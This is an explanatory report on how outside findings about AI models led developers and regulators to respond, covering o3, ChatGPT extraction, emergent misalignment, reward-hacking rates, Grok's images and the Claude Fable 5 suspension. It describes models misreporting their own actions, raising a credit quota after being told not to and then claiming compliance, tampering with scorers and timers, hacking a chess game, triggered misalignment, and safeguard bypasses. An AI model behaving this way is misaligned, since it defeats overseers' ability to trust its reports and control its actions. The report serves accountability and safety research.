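Transluce offered several possible explanations. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot do a task. A model trained with tools may also act as if it still has them when it doesn't. Missing reasoning may also have contributed, because OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their reasoning from one turn to the next. When a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, it could only say that it no longer had its reasoning or make something up. Transluce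 could not test these explanations properly without access to the training process.

#### OpenAI's response

The system card for o3, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, covered a related problem. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, but said it needed more research to understand the cause. PersonQA tests facts about the world, so a model could do well on it and still give false accounts of its own work.

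Apollo Research, which also had early access, got a result closer to Transluce's. It gave a model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. OpenAI described this test in the system card and warned everyday users about such discrepancies between what the models say and do. The card's section on outside assessments covered Apollo, the testing nonprofit METR and the security firm Pattern Labs, but not Transluce.

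When TechCrunch asked OpenAI about o3's hallucinations that week, a spokesperson, Niko Felix, replied in general terms that the company was still researching the problem in all its models.

OpenAI responded more substantially with GPT-5 in August 2025. During training, it had given the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception, which includes false accounts of the model's own actions, in 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning mode. In a harder test, staff removed the pictures from questions about pictures. o3 confidently described the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

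This change in training addressed the kind of fault Transluce had described, but Transluce may not have prompted the change. Apollo had reported similar behaviour, and OpenAI's own researchers had published work on cheating by reasoning models a month before o3 came out, so the company may already have been planning it.

### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

An older case is easier to follow because the researchers recorded the dates. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data*, which showed that people could get OpenAI's ChatGPT to reveal text from its training data. Many of the team worked at Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, and others were academics from several universities.

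A language model memorises some passages of its training data word for word, but the post-training that turns it into a chatbot normally keeps it from reproducing them. When researchers tested ChatGPT in the usual ways, it seemed to output very little memorised text. They then found an odd but simple kind of request that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce other text, some of it copied from the training data. These requests raised the rate at which it output memorised text about 150-fold.

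The researchers could not look at OpenAI's training data, so they checked ChatGPT's output against about nine terabytes of text they had collected from the internet. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly, since a match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. With about $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 separate passages, some containing real people's contact details, and they estimated that someone with more money could recover about a gigabyte. The method probably undercounts, because ChatGPT may have memorised text that was missing from the researchers' collection.

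The team discovered the flaw on 11 July and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August. The team then waited 90 days, a common embargo period in software security, and published on 28 November. Wired later reported that the researchers had worked with OpenAI to fix the problem before revealing it. In December, 404 Media found that ChatGPT was responding to such requests with a warning that they might violate its rules.

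The researchers distinguished between the exploit and the vulnerability, a distinction that applies to many AI faults. The exploit was the particular request, which a developer can recognise and block. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised training data and could be made to repeat it. Blocking the request, as the 2023 fix did, does not remove the memorised data. A longer version of the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2025, described another way to recover such text, by training the model further.

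### Emergent misalignment, 2025

Some findings give the developer nothing obvious to block. *Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues in February 2025, described a fault that appeared when they fine-tuned GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and OpenAI sold this to customers as a service.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing a coding request with an answer that contained a security weakness and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.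 The misaligned answers included arguments that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice in response to harmless requests.

The team ran several comparisons to find out why:

- It fine-tuned a model on secure code instead, and the misaligned answers did not appear. Training on code was therefore not enough to produce them.
- It kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The misaligned answers again did not appear, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the code matters more than the code itself.
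- It fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. This model accepted more such requests than the one trained on insecure code but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from simply losing safeguards.
- It trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The misaligned answers then appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who did not know it would probably have found nothing wrong.

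The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected, and the effect was weaker in an open model they tested. A customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work should not expect one answer in five to be hostile. Still, the comparisons are strong evidence that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. A company could cause it by accident if its training examples contained enough bad answers.

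#### OpenAI's follow-up study

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published in June 2025, OpenAI researchers first tested how general Betley and colleagues' result was. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had the same effect.

The researchers then analysed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. They found features that were more active after fine-tuning than before. The most important one also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. This is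 better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the effect.

The study also found that a small amount of further training on good examples, about 120 in one experiment, removed the misalignment. The toxic persona feature could become more active before the model's answers showed any problem, so developers might use it as an early warning.

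Outsiders could not have done all of this, because they had no access to GPT-4o's internal activity and no means of running reinforcement learning on o3-mini. But OpenAI might not have studied the question so soon without the outside result, which had surprised many people in the field. OpenAI's researchers named the earlier paper as their starting point, so it clearly influenced their research. They did not show that it also led OpenAI to change its fine-tuning service or how it trains its products.

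### Counting how often AI agents cheat

Researchers have also tested whether models cheat on the tasks they are given. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in how a task is set up or marked, without actually doing the task. As AI agents began to carry out long jobs on their own, several groups tried to measure how often this happens.

METR spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini before their release. According to the system card, METR found reward hacking in about 1% of o3's attempts, but the rate was much higher on some tasks. On one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by making the timer record a false result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) gave examples from several developers' models. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked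 about them, so ignorance of what the user wanted does not explain the cheating.

Other tests of o3 produced far higher rates. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told o3 to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program it could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won normally. The difference between 1% and 88% probably has a lot to do with the tasks. Most of METR's tasks could be done honestly, whereas o3 could win the chess game only by cheating.

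In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for five models in its cybersecurity tests. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody had prompted these models to cheat. An automated monitor checked the models' reasoning and actions, but it can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts to cheat in 67 of 475 tests, or 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked systems they had not been told to attack.

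The institute also asked the models about their conduct, and they called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More than a year after Transluce's study, models' own accounts of what they had done were still unreliable.

Even tests of the same skill can find very different rates of cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 37.1% of their successful attempts, whereas an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark. The gap is partly due to Kouremetis's figure covering only successes. In the Dreadnode study, a strict warning also reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models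 cheated more when they were told not to.

#### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It counts three behaviours as reward hacking: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

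| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Another round of tests could easily change the order of the leading models, but chance cannot explain the gap between them and Grok 4.7. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is a standard 95% interval, it is about as wide as one would expect from 140 independent runs. In 140 runs, a rate of 0.8% is one case of cheating and 4.1% is about six.

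Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan has a closer tie to OpenAI, whose models did best. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

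These ties do not show that the results are wrong. Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment for free, so others can examine it. Its tests do not always favour OpenAI either. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the best results on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. But a buyer would have good reason to wait for a group without such ties to repeat the tests before relying on the ranking.

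TechCrunch asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines for comment, and InternetUA's version of the article, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), includes no reply from any of them. This was only days after the tracker's launch, too early to conclude much about how developers will respond. Kolter hopes the tracker will lead companies to compete on safety, but that would only show in the scores of later models.

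### Why it is hard to prove that a study caused a change

The evidence that a study influenced the developer varies a great deal between these cases.

| Finding | Visible outcome | Evidence that the finding caused it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | A fix for the known exploit | Strong: the researchers reported one specific request, and ChatGPT later began to block it |
| o3's invented actions, 2025 | A general reply, then a change in training | Weak: the change fits the finding, but others had reported similar faults |
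| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | New research by the lab | Strong: OpenAI's researchers named the finding as their starting point |
| Gray Swan's cheating rates, 2026 | No visible reply in the first days | None so far |

When a developer changes a model without announcing it, outsiders first have to establish that it has changed, which can take a lot of testing. OpenAI reported reducing deception from 4.8% of replies to 2.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 710 replies from each version. Rarer faults require far more. Williams and colleagues measured one in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies. Detecting a fall by half in that rate would take about 134,000 replies from each version, and the developer may change the model again before the testing is finished.

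Researchers can also misread a change they detect. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They found that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was not. When the original team added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions. The model's behaviour had changed, but the first test made this look like the loss of a skill that GPT-4 may never have had.

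Saved evidence makes an unannounced change easier to prove. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI published test scores for GPT-6 Astra and then altered some of them without notice. 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026) reports that the model's hallucination rate was listed as 4.2% in a copy of the page from 2:23 p.m. and as 2.0% about three hours later. OpenAI restored the original figure after people produced screenshots. The change was to a web page, not the model, but researchers can keep similar records of a model by saving prompts, replies, dates and version names. A single saved reply is weaker evidence than a saved page, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently.

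Even when a model has measurably improved, published test results may not be the cause. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's tests and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Both models came out before Gray Swan launched its public ranking, so the ranking cannot explain the improvement. If Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a month after the launch, many readers would probably have credited Gray Swan. Anthropic had its own reasons to work on the problem, and in August its researchers had reported that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

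Researchers can estimate the effect of a report by comparing the reported fault with similar faults that nobody reported. If the reported fault falls from rate *a*₀ to *a*₁ and the others fall from *b*₀ to *b*₁ on average, the effect of the report is roughly (*a*₀ − *a*₁) − (*b*₀ − *b*₁). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reported fault falls from 5% to 2% and the unreported ones from 5% to 3%. The report then accounts for about one percentage point of the fall, and general progress for the other two. But the researchers would have to keep the unreported faults secret in the meantime, which is hard to justify if any of them could hurt someone.

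A developer can also improve its results on a published test without removing the fault, by training the model on the prompts the researchers released or on similar ones. Researchers can check for this by holding back some of their prompts until the developer claims to have fixed the problem. If the model then does well on the published prompts but badly on the hidden ones, the fix was too narrow.

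The most direct evidence of why a model changed would come from the developer's own records, such as the discussion in which staff decided to change the training. Few outsiders see these. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot programme that may give some outsiders closer access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors who will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. Assessors who work on site could learn much more about why a model changed than Transluce could in April 2025, but they would work under an arrangement with the company whose decisions they are judging.

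## When does an outside finding bring in governments?

In most cases so far, the developer alone decided what to do about a fault. Governments intervened much more forcefully after two findings in 2026. In January, regulators in several countries opened inquiries into sexualised pictures of real people that Grok had made on X. In June, the United States restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report by researchers at Amazon.

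### Grok's images of real people

Anyone on X can reply to someone else's post, tag Grok and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok posts the result publicly. During December 2025, users increasingly asked it to undress people in ordinary photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. From 31 December to 8 January, also nine days, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

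The European nonprofit AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests without a jailbreak, so its safeguards were weak or missing.

#### How many images there were

AI Forensics published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by subject, and used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By this classification, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

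About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through these by hand and found that 30 of them, or 0.15% of the sample, showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

The 53% figure depends on how Gemini classified the images. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions, but a check of that size can confirm the figure only to within about 10 percentage points. Data collection also stopped on 1 January, just as the surge began, and Bouchaud did not claim that the results held beyond the images collected.

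The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, covered more of the surge. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days between 29 December and 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH put the total at 4.6 million images, or about 231 for each one in the sample. Scaling up the counts gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

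If the sample was random, chance would shift the first estimate by only about 30,000 either way and the second by about 4,500. The definition of a sexualised image affects the estimates far more. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, which would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. CCDH also did not examine the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent.

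The Times counted only sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and one to find sexual content. After checking a selection by hand, they conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

| Count | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% with people in minimal attire |
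| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |

CCDH has a history of conflict with X. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, and although a court dismissed the case, his appeal was still pending in January. But the Times used different data and a different method and also arrived at well over a million images. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

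#### From jokes to restrictions

On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls, but a chatbot had generated the text, and Grok went on producing such images. Musk first responded by laughing at the pictures, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which put the blame on users. Three days later X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth and features. xAI answered press enquiries with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

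Officials were already acting. French authorities opened an inquiry on 2 January after two members of parliament complained. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content and review how Grok worked, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. The main steps over the next ten days were these:

- On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's regulator for online safety, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X answered in time.
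- On 8 January the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.
- On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The Times gives the date as 8 January, probably because of the time difference.
- On 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
- On 14 January California's attorney general began investigating xAI. At about the same time X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

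X's first restriction greatly reduced the number of harmful images, but anyone who paid could still make them. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

The share of images that showed minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its wider restriction only at the end of that period, so it may have tightened Grok before the announcement. Or paying users may have asked for fewer such images.

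#### What the restrictions missed

X's measures applied to Grok's account on the social network. Grok also had its own website and app, where xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025. Wired and AI Forensics reported on 7 January that people were using the website to make far more explicit pictures and videos than those on X. The later restrictions did not cover the website or the app, and on 20 January AI Forensics could still get sexualised images of people from Grok.

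The restrictions were inconsistent even on X, where Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when they told it that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. The June finding is weaker evidence about the safeguards than the Reuters test, because the images may date from before the restrictions, but it does show that xAI had not removed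 them.

#### Where the inquiries stand

Ofcom is still investigating whether X, as a social network, assessed the risk of illegal images, kept them from users and took them down quickly. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which produced the most explicit material. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, search services, and services that publish pornography. If a chatbot makes an illegal image for one user without searching the internet, and the user cannot share it with others on the service, the act generally does not cover that image unless it is pornographic. Even then, the duty is to keep children from seeing it.

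Other British laws could apply more broadly. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an inquiry into whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully. Three days later it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, in addition to the existing ban on sharing one.

Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October it paused the child-protection part of the case and concentrated on illegal content. It had found that accounts without age verification could still view some pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) acknowledges that this problem was not directly connected to the reports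 about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before making a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On the day the investigation opened, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said victims would not accept any delay, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. Nine months later, Ofcom had made no finding on the images and had promised only a further update before the end of the year.

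The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The case is based on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. They must also send the Commission a special risk assessment before adding a feature that would critically change those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the lack of such an assessment for Grok among the possible breaches.

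X's own reports seem to help the Commission. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that X has published three annual risk assessments and none mentions Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed, though X could argue that it is a separate product. The Commission had not announced an outcome when she wrote on 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation opened. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

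In the United States, victims and state governments have gone to court. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), Ashley St. Clair sued in January, and three teenagers in Tennessee brought another case. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety.

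SpaceX replied that it had acted promptly and that users had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some users of Grok's separate image generator may have done that. But on X around New Year, a plain request was enough, and the company took more than a week to impose its first limit. SpaceX evidently takes the legal threat seriously, since Clubic reports that it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

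### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such use. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

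Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On Friday 12 June, the US government placed both models under export controls, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

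The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of these events.

Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is a partner in Glasswing, so it stood to lose business from a suspension. That makes it unlikely that its researchers exaggerated the problem to hurt Anthropic. But it also means Amazon had an interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale when it later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

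#### What the government knew and feared

Anthropic writes that the controls came after the government "became aware" of Amazon's report. It does not say whether Amazon, Anthropic or somebody else gave the report to officials. If Anthropic had told the government and lost its product as a result, other developers would have a reason to keep such reports to themselves.

The company also gives no official reasoning beyond this order of events, but the controls suggest that officials worried mainly about foreign attackers reaching the abilities of the underlying model. The controls depended on nationality, and they covered Mythos 5 as well, although Amazon's researchers had tested the safeguards on Fable 5. The government also let the model with fewer safeguards return first, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

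#### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main argument is that attackers could already get the help described in Amazon's report from other models. It gave the report's tasks to less capable models and found that many, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. If this help was already available elsewhere, removing Fable 5 from the market would not have kept it from attackers.

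The argument also depends on how Anthropic designed the safeguards. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange, block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the bypass only unblocked requests within this margin, for routine defensive work. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

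This is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. The researchers showed the results they had obtained, but a more determined attacker might have used the same method on harder tasks that weaker models could not do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the company was judging its own product while that product was off the market.

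Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If its testers thought so even of the old safeguards, it is hard to justify more than two weeks of controls by the bypass alone.

On 12 June, the model had been public for three days, and officials did not yet have the comparison with weaker models, which was part of a review over the following two weeks. They had a report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model with unusual hacking abilities, but they could not yet know how widely the method worked. A short pause to find out would have been reasonable. But Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that probably no model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow bypass is enough for a suspension, no developer could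 rely on keeping a model with such abilities on sale.

#### The new classifier

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to stop it. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases.

That figure applies to one technique. As with the fix for ChatGPT's training data in 2023, blocking a known exploit does not show how well the safeguards would resist a different one. Someone who keeps trying can also get past safeguards that block most attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through may contain some information but not enough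 detail to help an attacker. The company also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and a hundred similar attempts from one account should be easier to notice than a single one.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often. Even a small increase can affect many people, because attacks are rare and coding requests are common. If, to use invented numbers, a million requests included 100 attempts to use the bypass, and the new classifier wrongly stopped an extra 0.5% of the harmless ones, it would block about 99 attempts and an extra 5,000 or so legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 99 attempts could have done, which Anthropic says is very little. The classifier may have been more useful for ending the suspension than for preventing attacks.

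Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting such findings and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Why officials acted, and whether the response fitted

| | Grok's images | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Pictures that anyone on X could see, followed by several counts | A technical report by a business partner |
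| Harm | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, an unknown share of them made without consent | Anthropic's account mentions none |
| First official step | A French inquiry two days after the surge began | Export controls three days after release |
| Strongest early measure | Blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia | Controls that led to a worldwide suspension |
| Change by the developer | A paid-only limit, then a wider limit on X, with gaps elsewhere | A classifier aimed at the reported technique |
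| Outcome | British and EU investigations still open | Controls lifted after 18 days |

In the Grok case, officials did not wait for researchers to measure the problem. The French inquiry began before AI Forensics published anything, and Ofcom contacted X on the day AI Forensics released its count. The much larger estimates from CCDH and the Times appeared on 22 January, ten days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation. Victims and other users had already made the problem obvious, and much of the material was probably illegal whatever the exact number. The counts made the scale harder to deny, and they may have helped the Commission decide to open its case on 26 January.

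Fable 5 caused no public outcry and had no known victim, but one report was enough to prompt government action because of the harm the model might do if misused. That concern may also explain why only the United States acted, since it could control exports by an American company and was already in close contact with Anthropic over new rules for advanced AI.

Officials responded too slowly to the harm from Grok. It posted millions of images in nine days, while the British and EU investigations have taken most of a year without a decision. Yet their pressure seems to have worked long before any ruling. X introduced the paid-only limit around Ofcom's deadline and the wider limit within about three days of the formal investigation. Press coverage and the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia came at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The wider limit also showed that X could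 quickly restrict the editing of real people's photographs. An early order to restrict it on X, the website and the app while the inquiries continued would have protected more people than a fine years later.

The response to Fable 5 was fast but poorly aimed. An American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner, and weaker models that could produce the same results stayed on sale. People who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to cybersecurity also lost access to it. Anthropic already had classifiers that could recognise cybersecurity requests, so the government could have asked it to block all such requests for a few days while officials tested the bypass.

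The contrast comes partly from the legal powers involved. Ofcom has to collect evidence and hear from the company before it can find a breach, and a court has to approve any order to block a service. The export controls took effect immediately, before Anthropic had finished testing Amazon's claims. Anthropic responded by offering officials earlier access to its models and calling for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

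## Where can a finder send a report, and what do developers accept?

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's business partners, found the bypass that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Most finders have no such connection and must use public channels such as feedback buttons in the product, mailboxes for safety problems, forms for security flaws, and bug bounties. Developers set out the clearest rules for flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs. A finder reporting misbehaviour such as flattery or invented facts often has only a button or a mailbox and may never get an answer.

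### The channels at five developers

The table below draws on the developers' own policies and two outside reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares bug bounties using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what happened when they used some of the reporting channels. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, so he has a working relationship with companies he criticises.

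| Channel | What the developer accepts there | Does the finder get an answer? | Does an NDA apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account controls | Staff sort the reports; no deadline | The announcement mentions none |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | No deadline | Yes |
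| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Yes, an acknowledgement within three business days | No, but finders need Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish |
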